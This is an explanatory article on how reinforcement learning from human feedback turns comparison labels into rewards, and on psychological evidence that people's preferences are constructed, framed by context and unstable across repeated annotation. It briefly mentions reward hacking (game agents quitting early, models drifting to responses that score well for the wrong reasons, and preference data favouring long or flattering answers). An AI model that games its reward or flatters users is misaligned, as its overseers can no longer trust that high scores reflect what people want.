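# Constructed, incomplete and context-dependent preferences as a problem for learning from human comparisons in AI training

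## How comparison labels become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and many developers of language models have used some form of it since. The method is useful because most people can read two explanations and pick one, even though nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone.

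The usual method treats each choice as a noisy reading of a ranking the person already has. Psychologists and economists have found that this assumption is often wrong. People may form a preference while answering, their answer may change with the wording or the other options shown, and for some pairs they may have no ranking at all. How much this affects an AI model depends on how developers use the choices.

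### From two responses to a score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea that a machine could infer its objective from pairwise preferences instead of numerical rewards to two research groups, which proposed it independently in 2011. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward by hand, and the system may find a way to earn it that the designer didn't want. The survey's examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

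The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 as the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. The model generates two responses to a prompt. An annotator (a person paid or asked to judge AI responses) reads both and picks one, and the record of that pick is a comparison label. The developers use many such labels to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement-learning stage, in which the reward model's score replaces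 the annotator's judgment.

A comparison label contains very little information. In some of Anthropic's early work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. The developers then reduced each mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model, as most others do.

The step from picks to scores uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of A is e raised to the power of a score r(A), the chance becomes

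P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Adding ten points to every score does not change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. The gap equals the log odds of picking A over B. If annotators pick A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero.

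To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, which for one label is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose a pair has 100 labels, 75 for A and 25 for B. The average loss is 0.69 when the reward gap between A and B is zero. It falls to its minimum of 0.56 at a gap of ln 3, then rises to 0.80 at a gap of 3 because the 25 labels for B add a large loss. The fitted gap is therefore the log odds of choosing A. Its size comes entirely from how often annotators picked A, since none of them stated how much better A was. A single label can't show how often people would pick A, so the gap for a pair with only one label depends on what the reward model has learned from similar pairs.

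### From a score to a trained model

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model that chases its score without restraint will drift towards responses that score well for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. They look for the model π that maximises

average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the language model at the start of this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's response probabilities have moved from π₀'s. β sets how strongly training penalizes that change.

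This problem has an exact solution. Apart from a constant, the objective equals −β times the divergence between π and one particular distribution, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best model is therefore that distribution:

π₁(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

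If A and B in the earlier example start out equally likely and A's reward is higher by ln 3, the optimised model at β = 1 produces A three times as often as B, which matches the annotators' 75%. Lowering β increases the ratio to 9 to 1 at β = 0.5 and to 59,049 to 1 (3 to the tenth power) at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction, so a moderate tendency in the labels can lead the model to give the preferred response almost every time.

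Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Developers solve the formula above for the score, which equals β times the logarithm of π₁/π₀ plus a term that cancels between two responses to the same prompt. They then substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparison labels.

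### What the method assumes about the person

With or without a separate reward model, the training target is to maximise a score minus the penalty. The loss takes only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response as inputs, so it leaves out the screen layout, the order of the responses and the annotator's hesitation. Using this loss commits the developer to four assumptions about the annotator.

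- The person can rank every pair. Two scores are either different or equal, so the person must either prefer one response or find the two equally good. No reward gap corresponds to "I cannot compare these".
- The rankings are transitive, and in a demanding sense. If people pick A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the gaps add up to ln 9, and they must pick A over C 90% of the time.
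- The answer does not depend on the way of asking. A response has one score, whatever the frame, meaning any feature of the asking that should not matter to the answer, such as wording, order, response scale or layout.
- Other options do not matter. The chance of picking A over B depends on those two scores alone, whatever other response is on the screen.

In economics, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy a few axioms, including completeness (every pair has a ranking) and transitivity. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a single score, and argues that essentially none of its conditions hold there. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive when the material is complex, and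 have many dimensions that the score reduces to one.

That is a practitioner's opinion from lecture slides, not a measurement, and the same practitioner also calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well. The two views are compatible, because a model that is wrong about how people choose may still predict most of their choices. The damage then depends on which choices it gets wrong and how strongly the optimisation acts on those errors.

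### Three ways a ranking can fail, and one way it does not

A decorator shows a homeowner two shades of off-white for a hallway. The owner has never thought about the matter, notices that the hallway is dark, and picks the warmer shade. This is a constructed preference, meaning that the owner formed it while answering, from whatever the question brought to mind, rather than recalling it. The choice is sincere, but a different consideration might have settled it if the decorator had mentioned scuff marks first.

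A diner choosing between two wines orders the cheaper one. On another evening the list includes a third, very expensive bottle, and the same diner now prefers the dearer of the original two. Such a preference is context-dependent. It changes with the frame, with the other options shown or with the assumed situation of use. (When a new way of asking puts the other of the same two options ahead, psychologists speak of a preference reversal.)

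Suppose a graduate has two job offers, a teaching post near her parents and a research post abroad. She knows both jobs well and describes them the same way no matter how anyone asks. Neither offer seems better to her, yet she would not call them equally good. Her preferences are incomplete because she finds the two jobs incomparable, which is different from being indifferent between them.

These conditions can overlap, but none of them implies the others. The hallway's owner may stick with the warm shade for years. Someone may have long preferred short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk, which is context-dependent but not made up on the spot. The graduate's difficulty may persist however much they reflect. In all of these cases, a forced choice, which requires picking one of the options, produces an ordinary label.

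Disagreement between people is a separate problem. If one friend always wants a comedy and the other always wants a thriller, each has a stable ranking, and the difficulty is how to combine them. Social choice theory has studied this since 1950, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a few basic fairness conditions at once. The two kinds of problem are easy to confuse in a dataset of comparison labels. Suppose again that 75% of the labels favour A. Three in four annotators might always pick A, every annotator might pick A three times out of four, or every annotator might always pick A when it appears first and choose at random when it appears second, with the two orders equally common. The reward gap is ln 3 in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the same person the same question more than once and vary the order.

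### Where human comparisons still enter training in 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward came entirely from human comparisons. Comparisons now supply only part of the reward, and for many tasks they supply none of it. A computer can assign the reward without human judgment when a mathematical answer matches a known solution or a program passes its tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a November study of one of NVIDIA's open models, describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as "now a standard stage of post-training", the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. NVIDIA's own report on that model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a pipeline in which the developers fine-tune on examples, apply checkable rewards, train several specialist "teacher" models and then merge the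 teachers' skills into one student model.

Rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a single right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria, an AI judge (an AI model that takes the human annotator's role) assesses each criterion, and the developers combine the results into one reward. This method depends heavily on the judge, and rubrics still leave room for taste. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest museum exhibits. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which anyone can count, while another requires the response to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery".

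Written principles are another substitute. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model receives a prompt, two responses and a principle from a written list, and picks the response that fits the principle better. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this a prominent example of AI feedback, which eases the human annotation bottleneck. The data still consist of comparisons, but people now contribute by wording the principles rather than by picking individual responses.

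Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI labels. Lambert estimates that a human comparison label costs about one dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a frontier model's judgment costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. However, his textbook also warns that human preference data can favour responses that are long, flattering or have an appealing opening. Collecting more labels does not average out these effects.

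Human comparisons are still used, however. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, describes an RLHF stage whose data include HelpSteer3, the company's preference dataset, and part of a public collection of human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare anonymous responses side by side. The rewards come from a generative reward model, an AI judge trained within the HelpSteer3 framework, which compares every pair of responses that the model being trained generates for a prompt. People's choices therefore influence that model indirectly, through a judge that learned from them. NVIDIA also used a generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and released the reward model alongside the main model.

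Outsiders don't know how much of the training signal for frontier models comes from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that crowd workers help to improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but the passage doesn't say how much of this work they do. It also states that training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how the model should behave. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no open model has been released with both its human preference data and its collection methods fully public.

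Checkable rewards have replaced human preferences where a right answer exists. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is none, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Annotators are also unlikely to have a settled view on these questions before they are asked.

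## How a question shapes the preference it asks for

If a person already ranks two options, how we ask should not change the ranking they report. Someone who would rather own a bicycle than a guitar should pick the bicycle over the guitar, and should also want more money to sell it. Economists call this principle procedure invariance. A related principle, description invariance, is that a ranking should not change when only the description of the options does. Both principles fail in experiments, in directions that psychologists can predict. Paul Slovic argues this in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of work that he and others had been doing since the late 1960s.

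### A likely win and a long shot

In 1968 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people who put a price on a gamble attend mostly to the amounts of money in it, while people who choose between gambles attend more to the chances. They reasoned that the same person might therefore choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the idea with pairs like this one:

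- Likely win: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one.

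The students chose the likely win 51% of the time, but put the higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. After picking the likely win, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. After picking the long shot, they priced the likely win higher only 6% of the time. The students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and were as confident in the choices they later reversed as in those they didn't.

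Could this be carelessness? Suppose that each student has one true preference in every pair and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let p be the share of cases in which the student truly prefers the likely win. Let a be the share of cases in which the likely win comes out ahead on both questions, d the share in which the long shot does, b the share of predicted reversals and c the share of opposite ones. The two error rates then cancel, which leaves

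p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left-hand side can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The right-hand side was about 0.29 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in two further ones, so no value of p fits. Even if p were one half, random errors would produce both kinds of reversal equally often, but the students made predicted reversals in 42.5% of all cases and opposite ones in 3.1%. The Bradley–Terry model also treats inconsistency as random variation around fixed scores, but this kind of inconsistency is not random.

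In the third experiment, the experimenter encouraged 14 students to answer carefully. He instructed each one alone, let them play the bets for real money, took them through every decision three times and reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. The experimenter then tried to persuade these students to change their answers, and described a "money pump" to those who still wouldn't. In a money pump, the student buys the long shot at the high price he gave it, swaps it for the likely win he says he prefers, and sells that back at the lower price he gave it. He loses the difference, and the cycle can then be repeated. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings about the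 bets.

### The casino and the economists

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas to address the objection that students playing for small sums have little reason to think hard. A professional dealer ran it as a game, and players bought chips with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports 53 completed games, each lasting one to four hours, by 44 people, including seven dealers. Players chose the likely win 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the long shot. They chose the long shot 255 times, and in 25 of those cases (10%) they later put a higher price on the likely win.

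The casino game also included bad bets, on which players could expect to lose. These addressed a more ordinary explanation, that people ask high prices because they enjoy playing or hope to gain an advantage. People who enjoy playing should be less willing to pay to avoid a bad bet. But when players had chosen a bet with a small chance of a large loss over one with a likely small loss, in 85 of 112 cases they offered to pay more to avoid the bet they had chosen than to avoid the other. The result for bad bets is somewhat less secure, because the analysis had to leave out about a third of those pairs, mostly ones in which a player asked for money for one bet and offered to pay to avoid the other. Stakes were also modest, with five-cent chips in most games, though one player lost $82.75.

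Preference reversals mattered to economists because their theories infer what people want from what they choose. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported a series of experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. The reversals persisted even when they raised the incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and for money already won, let people answer that they were indifferent, and had economists run the experiments.

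Other researchers tried harder to eliminate preference reversals. In 1982, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average. The same year, Reilly put the money on the desk in front of participants and increased the possible losses, which made reversals somewhat less frequent, but many remained. By then there was little doubt that the effect existed, and research turned to its cause.

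### Answering in the units of the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the prize, because it is already a sum of money, and then adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not far enough. This hardly affects the price of a likely win, since a 99% chance of $4 needs only a small adjustment, but it inflates the price of a long shot such as a 33% chance of $16, which needs a large one. In the first experiment, students priced the likely wins 7 cents below their average payoff and the long shots $3.56 above it. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, since people can compare one chance with the other and one prize with the other.

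The 1971 paper's second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this account. Students picked the likely win 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time otherwise, but the losses had no such effect on their prices. The relative size of the prizes was related to prices rather than choices, correlating at 0.55 with how many students priced the long shot higher and at −0.03 with how many chose the likely win.

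Psychologists later generalized the principle as scale compatibility, which holds that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. If that is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. In 1990 Slovic, Griffin and Tversky offered some bets with non-cash prizes, such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with the non-cash ones, so compatibility seems to explain a good part of the effect but not all of it.

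A more radical possibility was that people's preferences run in a circle, so that no set of prices could match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a test in 1990 to separate this from mispricing. Suppose Ana picks the likely win over the long shot but prices the likely win at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If each price is worth exactly as much to her as the bet, her preferences are circular, because she prefers a bet worth $3.50 to one worth $5. To check the prices, the experimenter has her choose between each bet and a sum between the two prices, such as $4. If she takes the $4 over the long shot, she priced the long shot too high. If she takes the likely win over the $4, she priced the likely win too low. Her choices themselves are circular only if she prefers the long shot to $4 and $4 to the likely win.

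Participants reversed their preferences between 40% and 50% of the time, which is the usual rate. About 10% of the reversals were circular, and the other 90% came from prices that did not match choices. Overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. The same researchers also found reversals when no risk was involved. When offered either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but participants priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

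Slovic warns that "overpriced" means only that the price is higher than what the person would accept in a direct choice. The test can't show which answer is the true one, and choosing has a bias of its own. People who train AI models on choices therefore can't assume that choices reveal what people want and that only prices distort it.

### The attribute that settles a choice

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic describe two programmes to reduce road deaths. One would limit deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other would limit them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When participants had to choose, 67% chose the programme that would save more lives.

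Other participants saw the same table with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good, a task psychologists call matching. Someone who thinks the 500-death programme would be just as attractive as its rival at $40 million must prefer the rival when the programme costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured the more expensive programme.

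This happens because most people regard lives as more important than money, and a choice lets them pick the option that saves more lives without saying how much money a life is worth. Matching requires people to state an exchange rate, so they have to give the $43 million difference some weight. The prominence effect is this tendency for the more important attribute to weigh more heavily in choices than in matching. Slovic had found an earlier form of it in 1975, when participants adjusted pairs of options until they considered them equal and later had to choose between them. If they had been indifferent, they should have chosen at random, but they tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute.

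*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, by Fischer and Hawkins (1993), extends the result beyond choice and matching. People favoured the option with the better main attribute most when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one. They favoured it least when they matched options or stated a money value, and rating scales fell in between. Asking people how strongly they prefer an option therefore does not remove the bias of a forced choice, since both questions lead people to use the same kind of reasoning.

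### One at a time or side by side

One of the students whose preference reversed in 1971 explained that the long shot looked different alone because "it wasn't being compared with something". In the classic experiments, people see both bets together when they choose but see each bet alone when they price it, so both the task and the view change. Christopher Hsee kept the task the same and changed only whether people saw the options together or separately.

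In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could use a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. All the students were asked what salary they would pay. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Those who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with good grades and $26,800 to the one with experience.

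The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but few could say whether 70 KY programs was a lot. When Hsee asked them how well they could judge each, on a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. An attribute that people cannot judge on its own has little influence when they see one option alone. It has more influence when they see two options side by side, because anyone can see that 70 is more than 10. Scale compatibility cannot account for this result, because the question was the same in both conditions.

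A number is hard to judge without background knowledge, which Hsee and colleagues illustrate with an admissions test. An officer who knows only that higher scores are better will have much the same impression of 590 as of 610. If the officer learns that the average is 600, the applicant with 590 will seem weak and the one with 610 good. If the officer instead learns the best and worst possible scores, the impression will improve steadily with the score, and more steeply if the range is narrow. So information about other people's scores can change how the officer ranks two applicants whose own scores are the same as before.

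When people see options separately, they can value a larger set less than a smaller one. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken. People who saw both sets side by side valued the larger one more. The joint judgement looks plainly better here, since nobody loses by owning seven extra pieces. It is less clear which judgement is better in an earlier experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, about a dispute between neighbours. When participants saw both settlements, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% found the even split more acceptable. People usually live with only one settlement, and may feel its unfairness long after they have forgotten the extra $100.

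Seeing the options together may also explain part of the original effect with bets. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments in which people chose bets or priced them. In both tasks, they favoured the riskier bets when they saw the bets separately and the safer ones when they saw them together. Scale compatibility would then explain less of the effect than its proponents assumed, although the drop in reversals with non-cash prizes is hard to explain without it.

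### Two descriptions of the same outcome

The effects described so far come from changing the task, but Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that changing only the wording can also change people's preferences. They asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme.

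Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording supplies, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before it. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives, saved or lost, is its square root. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so a person chooses the certain programme. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 16.3, so the same person, with the same attitude to lives, chooses the gamble.

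Researchers have disputed whether the two wordings mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better in one version than in the other. If so, some of the effect comes from ordinary interpretation of language, not inconsistency. For any frame, a researcher has to show that respondents took the two questions to be equivalent before calling their answers inconsistent.

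### A third option

Preferences between two options also change when a third appears. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the original two options but not clearly worse than the other, and more people then chose the option that was clearly better than the decoy. In 1989, Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which more people choose an option when a third one makes it the middle option.

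Simonson and Tversky gave examples of both in 1992. In one experiment, 36% of participants chose an elegant pen over $6. When the options also included a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share who chose the elegant pen rose to 46%. In another experiment, participants split equally between a $170 camera and a better one at $240. When the options also included a third model at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the $170 one.

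The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three or more options allows a new camera to take buyers from both of the others but requires the odds between them to stay the same. Those odds instead went from even to 2.6 to 1, so the gap between the two cheaper cameras' scores went from zero to 0.95, though neither camera had changed. The pen result is a bigger problem for the standard theory, because the new option increased the overall share of an existing one. No model with fixed scores allows that, however much random variation it adds to them, unless the variation depends on which options are offered.

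Tversky and Simonson proposed a formula for such cases in 1993. In it the value of an option is the sum of its own merits and a bonus from comparison with each of the others:

bonus = advantages / (advantages + disadvantages)

Disadvantages count more than advantages, and large ones count more than in proportion. For example, suppose three cameras score 3, 2 and 1 on price and 1, 2 and 3 on quality, and a disadvantage of one point weighs 2 while a disadvantage of two points weighs 6. In each pairing, a camera's bonus is its advantage divided by the sum of its advantage and its weighted disadvantage. The cheap camera and the middle one tie when compared alone, because each has an advantage of 1 and a disadvantage of 2 and so gets a bonus of one third. With all three on the list, the middle camera gets one third twice, for a total of 0.67. The cheap camera gets one third against the middle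 one but only 2/(2 + 6), or one quarter, against the expensive one, for a total of 0.58. The middle camera wins because it is never more than one point behind on price or quality. The same formula explains how a decoy works. The elegant pen has no disadvantage against the poor one, so it gets the full bonus of 1.

Economists have since tried to explain several of these effects with a single theory. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) observe in *Salience* that people notice whatever contrasts with its surroundings, surprises them or is prominent. The attributes people notice then carry too much weight in their decisions. Bordalo and colleagues argue that this explains framing and the influence of the menu, among other puzzles. The theory is attractively simple, but it still has to specify in advance what people will notice, and a separate mechanism such as compatibility sometimes specifies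 this more precisely.

### Building a preference from what is at hand

Slovic's review concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. It opens with an old joke about baseball umpires that Tversky and Thaler had used in 1990. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view. Simon (2008) repeats another comparison from this literature, that preferences are more the product of architecture than of archaeology.

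John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson reached a similar view by studying how people decide. In their account, people have several strategies. They can weigh every attribute of every option, which is thorough but tiring. They can also take whichever option is best on the most important attribute, or strike out options that fail some minimum until one remains. People pick a strategy by balancing the effort against the accuracy they need, so time pressure or a longer list may push them towards an easier one, which can lead to a different choice. On this view, the inconsistencies are a side effect of sensibly saving effort. Lichtenstein and Slovic had said much the same in 1971, when they declined to call the reversals irrational.

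People seem to bring fairly stable concerns to a question, and the question helps determine how much weight each one gets. This reading fits the experiments better than the stronger one, that people have no preference at all until someone asks. Participants in the road-safety study cared about lives and money in both conditions, and the question affected how they traded one against the other. People also reliably prefer more money to less, and whole plates to broken ones when they can see both sets. When one option is better on everything that matters, the weights make no difference, and any way of asking should give the same answer. The weights matter when options have different strengths, which is also when asking someone's preference is most useful.

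### Whether practice uncovers a preference

In 1996 Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences rather than making them up on the spot. On this view, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and a poor guide to their preferences. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they find out what they want and their choices become stable. The psychologists' results would then reflect their subjects' inexperience.

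Some good evidence supports the hypothesis. According to Slovic, experiments by Chu and Chu in 1990, and by Cox and Grether, eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe the second result more cautiously, saying that Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996) reduced how often reversals occur. Money alone had not been enough in the casino or in the experiments that followed Grether and Plott's. Some markets were not enough either, since Knez and Smith let participants trade bets in 1986 and still observed reversals. Reducing or eliminating reversals seems to require repeated experience of the penalties for inconsistency.

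But becoming consistent does not show that a trader has discovered a preference he already had. A trader who loses money because he chose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot can stop the loss by lowering his price or by switching his choice. Even an arbitrary ranking would stop it, as long as he stuck to it. A better test of discovery is whether people who start with different answers converge on the same one.

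In a 2003 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise for a certain sum, 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. Each person then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. People wanted more for longer noises, so each person's answers were orderly. Yet those who had first considered 50 cents asked for more than those who had considered 10, and the gap remained even after they had heard the noise repeatedly. Someone who saw only one group's answers would have concluded that its members knew what a minute of noise was worth to them.

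Both views can be right in different situations. A person who buys coffee every morning has tried the alternatives and remembers the bad ones, so it makes sense to say they discovered their taste. It makes less sense when people answer a question once and never see the consequences. An annotator who judges which of two replies is kinder and then moves on to the next prompt is usually in that position.

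### Which effects replicate

Reversals between choosing and pricing are among the most reliable of these findings. They appear with students and gamblers, with hypothetical and real money, and in experiments by researchers who hoped not to find them. They are less common when prizes are not in cash and when people state the price they would pay for a bet rather than the price they would sell it for. In the 1971 experiment with buying prices, the predicted reversal followed 51% of the choices that made it possible, compared with 83% with selling prices. The opposite reversal was more common with buying prices, at 27% compared with 6%.

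The framing effect is real but generally smaller than in the famous original result. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, more than 6,000 people in 36 groups answered a version of the disease problem, and the effect was clear but roughly half its original size. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing and risk found a modest average effect, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, with large differences between types of study. Results from the disease problem are therefore not a good estimate of how much wording matters in general.

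There is good evidence that people can prefer one option when they see two together and the other when they see each alone. In Hsee's first demonstration, students who saw two music dictionaries together offered clearly more for the larger one, which had a torn cover, than for the smaller one in good condition. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller one, but this difference was statistically weak (p = 0.1). Later experiments gave stronger results, and Hsee could make the reversal appear or disappear by changing how easy an attribute was to judge. In 2023, Vonasch and colleagues mostly succeeded in replicating Hsee's 1998 experiments.

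It is doubtful how reliably decoys change people's choices. In 2014 Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported that the effect appeared when options were described by a few numbers, such as a price and a quality score, and mostly vanished when people saw pictures or tried the products. Yang and Lynn, also in 2014, reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that people must notice that the decoy is worse and must not already strongly prefer one of the other two options, and that many of these tests did not meet those conditions. This is a reasonable defence of the original experiments, but it also limits what they imply elsewhere. Written answers to a prompt are not described by a few numbers, so a reader may not notice that a third answer is worse than one of the other two in every respect.

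## Whether annotators repeat their own answers

Annotators usually judge a pair of responses only once, so the developer cannot know whether the same person would give the same answer next week. Asking again makes it possible to measure response instability, the share of identical repeated questions that the same person answers differently. Most datasets of human judgments about AI contain too few repeats to measure this, so much of the evidence comes from political surveys and from studies in which people choose who should receive a kidney.

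### Repeats in data collected for AI

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for cases in which one annotator had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people chat with AI models and score the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The two scores were at least 15 points apart, which the researchers counted as inconsistent, in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). These are scores, not comparison labels, and a 15-point change affects a comparison only if it moves one response's score past another's.

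Neither figure is a rate of response instability, because most of the pairs were similar rather than identical. The researchers matched prompts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text's meaning. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the replies were not identical, so the annotator may have liked one reply better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs one counts. In a robustness check in the appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold but covers 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% are inconsistent.

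PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs the researchers thought one prompt deserved a higher harm score. In one pair, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the second asks for more graphic detail. An annotator who scored the second prompt 20 points higher did what the researchers expected, but the difference still counts towards the 35.7% of observations classed as inconsistent. Going by the breakdown in the appendix, more than 100 of the 240 inconsistent observations are of this kind.

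The other three pairs are a better test, since the researchers considered the prompts in each to be equivalent. An annotator's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. For example, one pair matches a question about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs with a question about where its chief executive went to college. The average score for the reactor request also fell from 80 to 65 with the new wording, so annotators as a group may have read the reworded version as less dangerous.

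Only 44 of the PRISM cases are exact repeats, with the same annotator, prompt, reply and model. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no opinion on the question. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as scores of 47 and then 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. In the last case, the researchers thought the annotator had a real but unsettled view.

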